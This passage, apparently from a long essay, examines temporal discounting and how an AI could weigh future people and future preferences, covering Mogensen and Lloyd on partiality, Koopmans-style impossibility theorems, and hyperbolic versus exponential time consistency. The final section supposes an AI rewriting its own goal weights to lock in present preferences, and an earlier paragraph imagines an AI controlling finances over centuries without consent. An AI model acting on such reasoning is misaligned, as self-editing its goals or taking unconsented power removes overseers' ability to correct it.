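People who do not yet exist cannot make offers to the billionaire as the places in Hanson's story do, so Hanson has the billionaire guess what they would offer. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, shows what can go wrong when no such market exists. Future people might gladly be poorer in exchange for a cleaner atmosphere, and people today might pollute less if paid enough, but the two groups cannot make this deal. Today's prices and interest rates therefore come from an economy without it.

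The terms of such a deal would also depend on who had the right to the atmosphere at the start. If people today may pollute freely, future people have to pay them to stop, but if future people have a right to clean air, people today have to pay them for permission to pollute. Hanson's story begins with a generous gift, so we cannot infer from it what people today owe to those they harm.

Kelleher raises a further problem for the advice to invest. A market return measures what investors receive, not what an investment does to everyone else. If the $131 million comes from a fund of coal mines, the people who receive it may also inherit more damage than the sea wall would have prevented.

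The money also has to reach future people. Kelleher criticises a common form of cost-benefit analysis that approves a policy if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. An AI would make the same mistake if it cancelled the sea wall because investment gives a better return, then spent the $1 million on people alive today, leaving future people without the wall or the fund.

Caplin and Leahy (2023), in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate*, examine how much it matters that prices reflect only the people who trade. People today who cannot borrow as much as they would like discount the future at more than the market interest rate, so leaving them out makes that rate too low as an average of everyone's preferences. Future generations care more about the future than people today do, so leaving them out makes it too high.

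This seems to favour a lower discount rate for projects that benefit future people, but Caplin and Leahy show that a government with enough power to move money between people can do better. Suppose a project costs $100 now and returns $400 in sixty years, while the market pays 3% a year. The government could drop the project and, a period later, take $100 plus interest from the people who would have paid for it. It gives this money to the next generation when they are young, takes it back with interest when they are older, gives it to the generation after them, and so on. Each generation in between breaks even, because at the market rate it values what it receives and what it later pays equally. The people who would have received $400 from the project get about $589 instead.

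Hanson's advice therefore still holds without future traders, but only if every government along the way keeps up the payments. If one generation keeps the money, the last generation receives nothing, so a project with a lower return may be a safer way to help it. An AI that ran for centuries might keep the payments going, but it would need power over the finances of people who had never agreed to the scheme.

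The inference from high returns to indifference is much weaker. Kelleher sets out a formula that economists take from Ramsey's work for an economy on its best path:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the market return, δ is the pure discount rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. If r is 5% and g is 2%, then δ is 3% when η is 1, 1% when η is 2, and zero when η is 2.5. So people who care equally about themselves and their descendants might still demand a 5% return, because they expect their descendants to be richer and need the money less.

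Hanson's 12,000-year fund is also poor evidence that people are indifferent to the far future. Its promised return of a googol is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it faces the same limit on growth as PhilGoetz's galaxy. People who decline to start such a fund may care about the far future but doubt that the fund could ever pay that return.

### Special duties to nearer generations

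Mogensen defends a pure discount on moral grounds. He agrees that people born later have the same moral status as people alive now, but says this doesn't oblige everyone to care about them equally. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, without thinking that she has a higher status or that strangers ought to value her more than others. Such reasons apply only to particular people, because of their relationships. Stern, who rejects pure discounting, called this the only ethical argument for it that has "some traction".

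The relationship Mogensen has in mind is kinship. The next generation are our children, or our nieces and nephews, the one after that our grandchildren, and each later generation is less closely related to us. If people may favour closer relatives, they may give each generation somewhat less weight than the one before. The reason for the lower weight is kinship rather than the date itself, but people born later are usually more distant kin, so he thinks a time discount can represent it.

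One of Parfit's two objections to this idea was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies with a case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Most people would see a much stronger reason against diverting it if the one were their own child.

Parfit's other objection was that kinship cannot justify a constant discount rate, and Mogensen agrees. People owe some concern to everyone, and kinship adds to it. The addition shrinks with each generation, but what they owe to any stranger remains. If a stranger has a weight of 1 and a relative t years away has a weight of 1 + b(t), the discount function is

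d(t) = (1 + b(t)) / (1 + b(0))

As b(t) falls to zero, d(t) approaches 1/(1 + b(0)) and goes no lower, so nobody may value a distant descendant less than a stranger alive today.

The limit rules out many discount rates that look ordinary. At 1.5% a year, one person now counts as much as about 1,710 people five hundred years from now. To justify that by kinship, people would have to value themselves more than 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks is excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that a future person's weight should never fall below 1/500. Even at that minimum, a trillion future people would count as much as two billion people today, so effects on the far future could still determine what people ought to do.

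Kinship also gives nobody a reason to favour strangers who live sooner. A rich country may have to choose between helping poor people abroad today and protecting those people's descendants from climate change. Most of its citizens are equally unrelated to both groups, so kinship doesn't justify a discount for them. Any discount based on kinship would also differ from person to person, since people have different relatives.

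Mogensen answers by asking what humanity should do together. Suppose one woman's son and another woman's daughter are drowning beside a stranger. The two mothers can save two people, but only by acting together. They should clearly save their children, though neither mother alone has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. In the same way, he argues, everyone alive today may together have a reason to favour the next generation, because its members are their children. He leaves open who belongs to this group, whether it can act as an agent, and how its reasons follow from those of its members.

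An AI has no children, so it would have to take over this partiality from the people it serves. If they are everyone now alive, the argument allows it to discount, down to the limit. Mogensen thinks morality requires only a little partiality between descendants but permits much more. Parents may buy their child an expensive present, but they may also buy a cheap one and give the rest of the money to charity. An AI that applied the full discount without asking the people it serves would be choosing the greatest permitted partiality for them. If the AI also acts for people not yet born, the argument gives it no reason to discount, because people born in 2100 will be as close to their own children as we are to ours.

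### Robust Temporalism

Lloyd goes further and rejects the premise that dates are irrelevant. His view, which he calls Robust Temporalism, is that being closer in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He also thinks people must sometimes save fewer lives sooner rather than more lives later, whereas Mogensen considers much of the favouritism optional.

Lloyd's main example is a woman trapped in a bunker with two missiles. One will kill all 5,000 people in a town in five days. The other will kill all 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. She can disarm only one. Many of the people he asked thought she should save the 5,000. Any constant discount rate above about 0.26% a year gives the same answer.

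Lloyd replies to Ramsey's charge of weak imagination that the towns may be so alike that people can picture both equally well. The possibility that people disbelieve the example is harder to rule out. Seventy years would normally be long enough to warn a town, move its people or find another way to stop a missile. The example excludes all this, but people may not fully accept that, in which case they are responding to an instrumental reason for saving the nearer town.

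Lloyd also tries to explain why closeness in time could matter. A person can only have duties about events that they can still influence. The woman in the bunker and the people of the first town will have duties about almost the same events, whereas those of the second town will live too late to affect the next seventy years. Lloyd suggests that sharing responsibility for the same events is a relationship that creates special duties, as friendship or a common nationality does. The argument does not justify neglecting people who are far away in space, because two people who need rescue at the same future time share equally many events with the rescuer, wherever they are.

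The relationship seems too weak for this purpose. Lloyd has not yet defined how far two people's responsibilities overlap, and most strangers who share a duty to worry about next year's events do not feel like friends. Mogensen judges that a similar bond, between people who live through the same moment in history, could give only very weak reasons.

Like Mogensen, Lloyd thinks the weight given to future people must have a lower limit. With any constant discount rate, one person today eventually outweighs a billion people at some future date, which is only 404 years away at 5% a year. Lloyd finds this extremely implausible, because the general duty to save people remains even when nothing strengthens it. His curve therefore levels off above zero, and he accepts that duties will sometimes change as time passes as a result.

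They may disagree about how low the limit is, which matters for a choice Lloyd considers. A donation of $3,500 could save one life by preventing malaria. On the most favourable estimate he discusses, it could instead add 500 expected future lives by lowering the risk that biotechnology causes human extinction. If each of those future lives has a weight below 1/500, the donor should choose malaria prevention, and Lloyd thinks it reasonably plausible that the weight is that low. Mogensen's suggested limit is exactly 1/500. On the least favourable estimate, $3,500 adds only half an expected future life, so malaria prevention is the better choice even without a discount.

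A limit that low is awkward for Lloyd, because his extra duty exists only between people who can have duties themselves. Newborn babies can't, so people would owe them only the general duty, which is the curve's lower limit. If that is less than 1/500 of what people owe to an adult today, saving one adult comes before saving 500 babies, unless some other relationship strengthens the duty to the babies.

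If Lloyd is right, an AI with moral duties of its own should discount whether or not anyone asks it to. It is less clear that it should discount when it acts for everyone. We expect a judge to ignore friendships, and an AI that represents both towns may likewise have to ignore which is closer in time. Lloyd could reply that governments rightly favour their own citizens, so not every public role requires impartiality. That reply works for an AI that serves only people alive today. But if the AI also serves the 6,000 people in the later town, the date on which it decides seems a poor reason to let them die.

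## What goes wrong when nothing is discounted

An AI that accepts the moral objection and weights every date equally faces a different problem if the future may never end. One unit of benefit a year forever adds up to infinity, and so do two units a year, or one unit a year after a thousand years of misery. An AI that prefers the larger total therefore cannot rank these futures. It cannot easily ignore them either, because if it sees even a one-in-a-billion chance that an endless good future will follow whatever it does, all its plans have the same infinite expected total. It then has no reason to prefer either of Ana's treatments.

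A constant discount rate makes the totals finite. With a factor of 0.99, one unit a year forever is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

and two units a year are worth 200. But the weights have to fall fast enough. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt) leaves the total of a steady reward infinite. With k = 1/19, one unit a year adds up to 100 after about 3,550 years and then keeps growing without limit. An AI that copied this curve from people would discount as they do and still have the problem.

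### Lessons and savings without end

The LessWrong commenter who defended basic discounts illustrated the problem with his example of a man who plays go in a coffee shop forever. The man gains one unit for each win and loses one for each defeat. Suppose he plays around the clock, finishes three games an hour and wins 60% of them, for a net gain of about 101 units a week. A professional offers him a week of lessons that would turn 1% of his defeats into wins. He would give up 50 units for the lessons and about 101 by missing a week of play, or about 151 in total. In every later week he would gain about 4 more units than before, so he would recover the loss after 38 weeks and keep benefiting from then on.

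A second week of lessons helps slightly less, since he has fewer losses left to turn into wins, but it still eventually adds more wins than he gave up by not playing that week. The same is true of every later week. If he always takes the option with the better long-run result, he takes lessons forever and never plays again.

| How he values the future | Weeks of lessons before he starts playing |
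|---|---|
| Discount of 5% a year | 209 |
| Discount of 1% a year | 363 |
| No discount, but the game ends after 1,000 years | 590 |
| No discount and no end | He never starts |

Discounting gives him an answer, but the answer depends heavily on the rate, and nothing in the example tells him which rate to use.

An asset that grows while unspent can trap an AI in the same way. Suppose an AI manages a medical fund that could spare patients 10 hours of pain today, and one more hour for each year the AI waits. Spending next year always beats spending this year, so the AI never spends anything, and the patients end up worse off than if it had spent the fund on the first day. With a discount of 5% a year, the best time to spend is after nine or ten years. With a discount of 1%, it is after 89 or 90 years. If the fund's benefit instead grew by 6% a year, waiting would always look better even with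 a 5% discount, because 1.06 × 0.95 is more than 1.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans found this problem in a model of a whole economy and called it "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Shiell (2005) explains how it arises in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*. A planner counts everyone's wellbeing equally, and the population grows at a constant rate. People today can save so that a later generation can live better by using up some of the capital. The longer the planner waits, the more people can share this splurge, so the planner always postpones it and, in the limit, the economy saves everything.

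Koopmans avoided this by counting only the average person's wellbeing in each period, however many people were alive. He then added up how far each period fell short of the best level the economy could sustain, which can give a finite total without a discount. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he found that with this method, zero was the smallest discount rate for which his model had a best plan. But the method gives someone born into a large generation less weight than someone born into a small one. Koopmans saw no way to give everyone equal weight in a population that grows forever.

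Shiell proposes ruling out any plan in which consumption per person ever falls. This excludes splurges, because they use up capital and lead to a fall, so nobody has a reason to save for one. But later generations must then limit themselves to the sustainable level, even when they could consume more.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

These examples might only show that adding up benefits is a crude way to rank futures. Several theorems address whether any other ranking could do better.

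Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started from simple conditions on how someone ranks endless consumption plans, and proved that they imply impatience for certain broad classes of plans. In 1972 he derived the full exponential formula. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out the five conditions of the later theorem:

- **Continuity:** a tiny change in every period cannot drastically change a plan's place in the ranking.
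- **Sensitivity:** a change in the first period alone can make a plan better or worse.
- **Independence:** trade-offs among some periods do not depend on what happens in the others.
- **Stationarity:** if two plans have the same first period, deleting it and moving everything else forward does not change which plan is better.
- **Monotonicity:** a plan that is at least as good in every period is at least as good overall.

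Anyone who accepts all five must rank plans by a discounted sum, in which each period gets a fixed fraction of the previous period's weight.

Much of the argument against equal weights depends on continuity. Under continuity, an arbitrarily small change in each year cannot turn a good plan into a bad one. Suppose a plan loses 1,000 units now and then yields a permanent gain of 0.001 units a year. With equal weights, the gain makes up for the loss after a million years, so the plan is worth choosing. Any smaller gain above zero also makes up for the loss eventually. At exactly zero, though, the plan is a pure loss, so equal weights violate continuity. Someone who thinks that a tiny permanent gain is worth any temporary loss can reject continuity, and the theorem then gives them no reason to discount.

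The theorem also leaves open the discount rate, on which long-term decisions such as those about climate change largely depend.

There is also dispute over whose preferences the theorem describes. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) argues from Koopmans's 1960 introduction that he had a single consumer in mind, not a society deciding between generations. The economist Kenneth Arrow later applied the result to society and called it a "crushing answer" to those who rejected discounting. Koopmans said he had an ethical preference for treating generations equally, but he gave it up because it conflicted with the other conditions. In his Nobel lecture he called the resulting neglect of distant generations "perhaps a pity, but not a sin".

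In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) explicitly required equal treatment of time periods, so that swapping the benefits of any two periods leaves a plan exactly as good as before. He proved that no complete ranking of plans can meet this requirement while also being continuous and ranking a plan higher whenever one period improves and none gets worse.

The conflict is easy to see if two plans count as close when they are identical for a very long time. Take a plan whose only good year is the first, and swap that year with the second, then the third, and so on. Equal treatment implies that none of these swaps makes the plan worse. But the swapped plans get closer and closer to a plan with no good years. Continuity then implies that this plan is at least as good as the original, even though it is plainly worse. The AI with the medical fund makes a similar mistake,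 because it loses everything by delaying forever even though each delay is harmless. Diamond's result also holds under a stricter definition of closeness, which requires that two plans never differ much in any period.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that dropping continuity is not enough if the ranking has to come from a numerical score. No score can both treat periods equally and rise with every improvement, even if each year is simply good or bad. The proof runs roughly as follows:

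1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order. For each number z between 0 and 1, let plan A(z) have a good year in position n whenever the nth fraction is below z.
2. Let B(z) be the same plan with one more good year. B(z) must score higher than A(z), so there is a gap between their scores.
3. For any larger number y, A(y) has infinitely many good years that A(z) lacks. After at most one swap, B(z) has only good years that A(y) also has, and fewer of them. So A(y) scores higher than B(z).
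4. The gaps for different values of z therefore never overlap, and each contains a fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score can exist.

A complete ranking can still treat periods equally and respond to every improvement if it doesn't have to come from a score. Lauwers reports that Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved this in 1980. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assert that an object exists without describing it. Lauwers and William Zame later showed that no such ranking can be described explicitly. A programmer therefore cannot write one down for an AI to use.

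This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because an AI only has to compare plans that it can describe. There are no more finite descriptions than fractions, so the last step of Basu and Mitra's proof fails for them. One could list the describable plans and rank each one consistently with those before it. But where equal treatment and sensitivity don't settle a comparison, the ranking would depend on the order of the list, which is no reason to prefer one future to another.

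### Ranking futures without a discount

Tim Tyler thought infinity was no real difficulty, since an agent could maximise its total over T years and let T grow without limit. The medical fund is a counterexample, because the best plan for T years is to spend it all in year T, and as T grows this becomes a plan never to spend it.

The overtaking criterion uses the same idea more carefully. It ranks one future above another if its running total stays ahead from some date onwards. Lauwers gives a forest example that it handles well and discounting handles badly. If each generation cuts wood at a sustainable rate, each gets 0.25 units forever. Alternatively, n generations hold back and get 0.1 each, the next n cut everything they can and get 1 each, and everyone after them gets nothing because the forest is gone. If each generation's weight is 5% below the last, this second plan scores higher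 than preserving the forest when n is 16. If the weight falls by only 1%, it still does when n is about 79. The overtaking criterion ranks preservation higher for any n, because the sustainable plan's running total keeps growing and eventually passes the other plan's, which has stopped.

The overtaking criterion gives no ranking when the lead keeps changing. Suppose one future gives 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, while another gives 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2. The first is one unit ahead after every odd year and one unit behind after every even year, so neither overtakes the other. There may also be no best plan, as when someone divides a cake over an endless future. If the benefit of a slice is the square root of its size, dividing the cake equally over N days gives a total of √N, which grows without limit, but dividing it equally over infinitely many days leaves nothing to eat on any of them. Chichilnisky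 and colleagues note that neither overtaking nor its close relatives solve this problem. Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016), in *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time*, construct a growth model with a unique best steady state but no overtaking-optimal plan from any nearby starting point. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that no numerical score can reproduce the overtaking ranking, so an AI could not follow it by scoring each plan and choosing the highest.

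Lauwers accepts that an unbiased ranking will have gaps. Chichilnisky and colleagues object that someone who makes a series of choices with an incomplete ranking may behave unpredictably, even when there is no uncertainty in the situation. This matters for an AI because it has to act even when its ranking doesn't compare the options.

Long-run averages compare futures by their benefit per year or per hour over an endless period. They can settle whether the go player should play fast or slowly. If he plays one game an hour and wins 70%, he gains 0.4 units an hour. If he plays three and wins 60%, he gains 0.6, so he should play fast. But a long-run average is unaffected by anything that lasts only a limited time. A billion years of torture followed by an endless good future has the same average as the good future alone. Graciela Chichilnisky proposed combining a discounted sum with a term for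 the long run, so that neither the present nor the distant future alone determines the ranking. Shiell accepts that this criterion is complete and balanced, but objects that it still does not treat people impartially.

Bounded utility limits how valuable a whole history can be. This keeps all expected values finite, so a one-in-a-billion chance of an endless good future no longer outweighs Ana's treatments. Limiting each year's benefit would not do this, since infinitely many small benefits can still add up to infinity. But a limit on the value of the whole history does not prevent endless waiting. If a fund is worth 1/2 today, 2/3 next year, 3/4 the year after and so on, its value never reaches 1, yet waiting another year is always better.

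Yudkowsky called it a "grave sin" to give an AI a bounded utility function if one's own is unbounded, because it could destroy an infinite amount of value. Tyler replied that a finite brain with limited levels of dopamine is unlikely to represent unbounded utility. Others pointed out that a finite brain can hold a rule that covers infinitely many cases, such as always preferring that fewer people be tortured. But a bounded utility function can also fit that rule, with each additional victim lowering utility by less than the one before. To tell whether people's utility is bounded, an AI would have to learn which gambles they would accept when very large numbers of lives are at stake.

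### Horizons and discount factors in AI designs

Many designs avoid infinite totals by limiting how far ahead the AI looks. The original version of AIXI, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, maximises total reward over a fixed lifetime. Yudkowsky had AIXI partly in mind when he complained about AI designers who could not make their mathematics work for an endless future and so cut off planning after a thousand years. He objected that such an AI would be willing to blow up the galaxy as long as the explosion happened at least 1,001 years later.

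Exponential discounting at 5% a year has nearly the same fault, because it gives people a thousand years away almost no weight. A cut-off gives the go player a sensible answer only because it is a fixed date. If the AI with the medical fund always looks a thousand years ahead, it will always plan to spend the fund at the end of that period, which moves a year later every year.

In reinforcement learning, the discount factor mostly serves the designer. It keeps totals finite, stands in for risk, and, as Schultheis and colleagues point out, encourages an agent to find short routes that save time and energy. With a factor γ, a steady reward is worth 1/(1 − γ) times one step's reward, so designers often treat that number as the agent's effective horizon. A robot that acts once a second with a factor of 0.99 has a horizon of 100 seconds, and a reward an hour away has almost no weight. This may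 help the robot learn to walk, but it isn't meant to describe how much the robot's owner cares about the next hour.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, looks for mathematical guarantees on a learning AI's regret, which is how much worse it does than an AI that knew its environment from the start. These guarantees depend on the discount. If it is steep, early mistakes make up much of the total regret, and no strong guarantee is possible. As the discount factor approaches 1, the AI has longer to benefit from what it learns, and a good learner's average regret approaches zero. But this limit shares a weakness with long-run averages, because a century of damage counts for nothing if the AI later recovers. If an early mistake can do permanent harm, the guarantee may fail. One of Kosoy's proposals therefore lets the AI leave risky decisions to a human adviser.

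### Whether a finite universe removes the problem

Tyler's other answer was that the universe will not support life forever, and that people can barely see ten years ahead. If the AI is certain that everything ends by some date, and each year's benefit is limited, every total is finite and the AI can weight all years equally. But even a tiny probability that the physics is wrong and the future is endless makes the expected totals infinite again.

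The expected undiscounted total can be infinite even when the end is certain to come, if its date is unknown. Under Sozou's assumptions about an unknown risk, the chance of surviving to year t is 1/(1 + kt). This falls towards zero, so the end is certain, but the expected number of years before it is infinite. An AI that applied his reasoning to human extinction would be certain that humanity will end and still have no finite total to maximise.

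According to Chichilnisky and colleagues, the AI can maximise expected total utility without any pure discount if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and each life's utility has an upper and a lower bound. Each generation then counts in proportion to its size and its chance of existing. But whether the number of people is finite depends partly on what the AI does, and that condition may fail under the plans that protect humanity best. If the AI could halve the yearly risk of extinction every century, humanity would have a positive chance of never dying out, and the expected number of people could be infinite.

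Arrow's other argument for discounting, which he called the weak one, also applies when the future is long but finite. He thought it unacceptable to demand very high savings from any generation, and weighting generations equally can require such savings if the future is long enough. If giving up one unit today yields 0.001 units a year for a million years, the total return is 1,000 units. The AI with the medical fund would no longer wait forever, but it would make every generation except the last go without. Arrow's objection is moral, and a limit on what the AI may ask of any generation would address it more directly than a discount rate would.

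### Mathematical convenience as evidence

The commenter who defended discounting thought Yudkowsky should not demand a zero discount rate until someone had found mathematics that could handle it. Yudkowsky thought AI designers had to find that mathematics rather than change the goal to suit the mathematics they had. The two were partly arguing about different things. A designer who needs a working system may have to use some discount for now, but this does not show that the people the system serves discount the future.

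Koopmans described his method as a series of "logical experiments", in which he applied ethical principles to simple models to see what they would lead to. Such experiments can provide indirect evidence about people's values. Most people who learned that equal weights would keep the medical fund locked up forever would presumably reject that plan, so they do not simply want the largest undiscounted total in every case. They might have a discount, a limit on sacrifice, or a rule that someone must eventually use the fund, but the AI could not determine which from this example.

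The result of such an experiment can also depend on an assumption unrelated to values. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a discussant pointed out that Koopmans had started time at zero. If time instead stretches back forever, a positive discount rate gives the distant past unlimited weight, and in a stationary economy zero is the only discount rate that works. To learn how much Ana cares about pain in thirty years, an AI would have to see how she chooses between benefits at different dates when all the totals are finite. Whether time had a beginning is no evidence of her preferences.

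## Time consistency and the choice of which self to extrapolate

Koopmans's conditions describe how someone ranks plans at a single moment. Another argument for exponential discounting concerns how the same person ranks those plans later. Hyperbolic discounters may come to reject a plan they earlier preferred, and an AI that serves them has to choose between their earlier and later preferences.

### The gym membership

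*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows this with a small example. Ana can buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1. One period later she can exercise, which has a reward of −16, and one period after that she enjoys the results, which have a reward of 30. She can go home instead of buying or exercising, for a reward of 0. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

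Before she buys the membership, the full plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

so it beats going home. Once she has the membership, the exercise is immediate and the enjoyment is only one period away, so exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and she would rather go home. This change of mind, which no new information explains, is a preference reversal. Exercising is worthwhile only if the enjoyment has more than 16/30, or about 53%, of the weight of the exercise. Before the purchase it has two thirds of that weight, and at the gym it has half.

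With exponential weights, the full plan is worth −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ) before the purchase. The part in brackets is the value of exercising once she is at the gym. If it is negative, the membership can't be worth buying. An exponential discounter who buys the membership therefore always uses it.

### Which discount functions are consistent

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz proved that people who apply the same discount function from each new present stick to their plans in every case only if the function is exponential.

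The relative weight of any two dates has to stay the same as the dates approach. For two dates one period apart, the relative weight of the later one is d(t + 1)/d(t) when the nearer one is t periods away, and d(1)/d(0) = d(1) when the nearer one arrives. These have to be equal for every t, so each weight is d(1) times the one before it, and d(t) = γ^t, where γ = d(1).

The proof depends on restarting the discount function from each new present. Strotz separates weights that depend on how far away a date is from weights that depend on which date it is. For example, he might care more about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. That extra weight stays the same as the day approaches, so it doesn't cause his preferences to reverse.

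*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that an agent whose weights may change in any way as it ages is consistent exactly when its weights at each later time are its original weights, all multiplied by the same number. Any fixed schedule of weights for calendar dates meets this condition. If Ana attaches the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to three particular dates and keeps them there, exercising is still worth −8 + 10 = +2 when she reaches the gym, so she goes through with it. An AI that discounted by 5% a year in the 2030s and by 2% a year in the 2040s would also be consistent, as long as it had attached those rates to those decades from the start.

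Theorists use such schedules for AI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives each time step a fixed weight and, as time passes, divides the remaining weights by their total. This scales all the remaining weights by the same factor, so it changes no decision. The weights must have a finite sum, which rules out ordinary hyperbolic discounting.

With a fixed schedule, however, the starting date matters. If the schedule is a hyperbola that starts on launch day, the AI's discount rate falls over time. Two AIs with the same schedule but different launch dates could therefore evaluate the same treatment for Ana differently.

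### What time invariance leaves out

The LessWrong commenter who defended basic discounts relied on a principle he called the time invariance of moral preference. It requires that someone deciding today and someone deciding a century from now give the same value to a life one year ahead of them. He rejected the stronger principle that a life next year and a life 101 years from now have the same value today, which amounts to a zero discount rate. But he thought the weaker principle requires discounting to be exponential.

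It doesn't. A hyperbolic discounter who restarts the curve every day satisfies the weaker principle perfectly, since a life one year ahead always gets the weight d(1). Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows what is missing by separating three properties. Suppose Ana chooses between $100 and a larger sum a week later:

- Stationarity: her choice today is the same whether the $100 would come now or in four weeks, with the larger sum always a week after it.
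- Time invariance: her choice today about $100 now is the same as her choice in four weeks about $100 at that moment.
- Time consistency: her choice today about the payments in weeks four and five is the same as her choice about those payments when week four arrives.

Each property equates a different pair of the same three choices, so any two properties imply the third. The defender needed both time invariance and time consistency to get stationarity, and with it the exponential form.

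| How someone discounts | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, always at the same rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolically, from each new present | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolically, from one fixed date | No | No | Yes |
| Exponentially, but with a new rate for all future dates each year | Yes | No | No |

The defender was right that none of this requires a zero rate. A person who always discounts by 5% a year, or by 50%, has all three properties. Consistency therefore can't settle his dispute with Yudkowsky about whether the rate should be zero.

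Halevy also ran an experiment in which 117 students made all three choices. They chose between $100 and sums from $99 to $110 a week later, and some of them received what they had chosen. Fifty-six students were time consistent, and 15 of those did not have stationary preferences. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 had made stationary choices on the first day, so testing them only once would have missed the inconsistency. Twenty-four of the 61 became more patient as the payments approached, the opposite of what hyperbolic discounting predicts. Halevy suggests that a shortage of cash explains some of the changes. An AI that saw a student's choices on only one day could not safely predict a reversal or rule one out.

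Violating stationarity is not in itself a fault. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, imagines someone planning three meals who prefers fish-vegetables-fish to vegetables-fish-vegetables. If a meal of fish came before either plan, they might prefer the second plan, to avoid having fish twice in a row. This reversal violates stationarity, although the person never disagrees with a later self about any meal. Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point with a preference about when to drink wine, and concludes that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none.

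### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

Skalse and Abate define three types of agent by how they deal with preferences that will reverse. A resolute agent keeps to the plan that was best by its initial weights. A naive agent takes the first step of whatever plan looks best now, without considering that it may not take the later steps. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best first step given those choices.

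| Type of agent | What it does in the gym example | Value by its weights at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys the membership and exercises | +1 |
| Naive | Buys the membership and goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home without buying | 0 |

For an exponential discounter, the three types choose equally good plans.

Sophistication avoids the wasted fee, but it may not give a single answer. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop now for a reward of 1/2, next period for 2/3, the period after for 3/4, and so on. It cares equally about this period and the next, and about nothing later. A naive agent always plans to stop next period and never does. A sophisticated agent should stop now if it expects its next self to wait, but should wait if it expects its next self to stop. Both expectations can be correct, so the agent could get either 1/2 now or 2/3 next period.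 Lattimore and Hutter take this as another reason to give agents consistent weights.

### Which Ana the AI should follow

Suppose an AI advises Ana before she buys the membership. If it follows the preferences she has now, it should buy the membership and arrange things so that she can't back out. If it follows the preferences she will have at the gym, it should save her the fee.

The AI could also look for a bargain between her two selves. Suppose it can arrange a treat at the gym that will be worth 2 units to her, but arranging it makes her 1.5 units worse off now. The plan is worth −1 − 1.5 − 14/2 + 30/3 = +0.5 by her present weights. Exercising will be worth −16 + 2 + 15 = +1 by her weights at the gym. Both selves prefer this to going home, so the AI should buy the membership and arrange the treat.

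If no treat is available, the AI has to weigh one self against the other. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth 2 units more than going home by her earlier weights and 1 unit less by her later ones. Weighting the selves equally favours exercise, but an AI that counted the later self more than twice as much as the earlier one should take her home. The AI can't learn from her choices how to compare a unit for one self with a unit for the other. Strotz wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", so that judging what is best for one person raises the problem of comparing benefits to different people.

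The same difficulty can affect decisions that are decades apart. Suppose Ana discounts hyperbolically with k = 1/19 and can have only one of two treatments. One will spare her 10 hours of pain in 2050, and the other will spare her 15 hours of equally bad pain in 2065.

| Year in which she decides | Weighted value of the 2050 treatment | Weighted value of the 2065 treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
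| 2040 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 2050 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

Ana prefers the later treatment until 2039 and the earlier one after that. An AI that extrapolates her wishes once, in 2030, will book the later treatment and keep the booking. An AI that repeats the extrapolation every year and acts on the latest result will book it and then cancel. More knowledge might not help, because Ana isn't wrong about either treatment, before or after her preference changes.

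Strotz was willing to trust people's decisions about their own future as long as none of the dates was close. He thought Mr Smith could weigh the importance of Mr Smith in 1960 against Mr Smith in 1970 as well as anyone else could, and he suggested waiting a couple of years before such a decision took effect. His main worry was people who take an immediate pleasure and suffer for it later. Such a delay works for someone whose discount falls sharply at first and then levels off. But it does not settle whether to follow Ana in 2030 or Ana in 2040, who disagree even though both are at least ten years away from either treatment. Strotz thought the ethical questions were "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

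### An AI that can rewrite its own weights

People who expect to change their minds sometimes restrict their own future choices. Strotz calls this precommitment and uses the example of Ulysses, who had himself bound to the mast. Strotz chose to receive his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant earning less interest on the money. He thought people would precommit much more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities.

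A program that can edit its own goals could precommit far more easily. Suppose an AI has Ana's discount function and faces the gym problem. By its weights before the purchase, it will get −1 if naive and 0 if sophisticated. If it first rewrites itself so that the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 stay attached to their present dates, it will buy the membership, exercise and get +1. It therefore has a reason to freeze its present weights, as it does whenever it expects a later reversal that is bad by those weights. Once it has frozen them, it is consistent and has no reason of this kind to change them again. An exponential discounter never has such a reason, because its later selves already agree with it.

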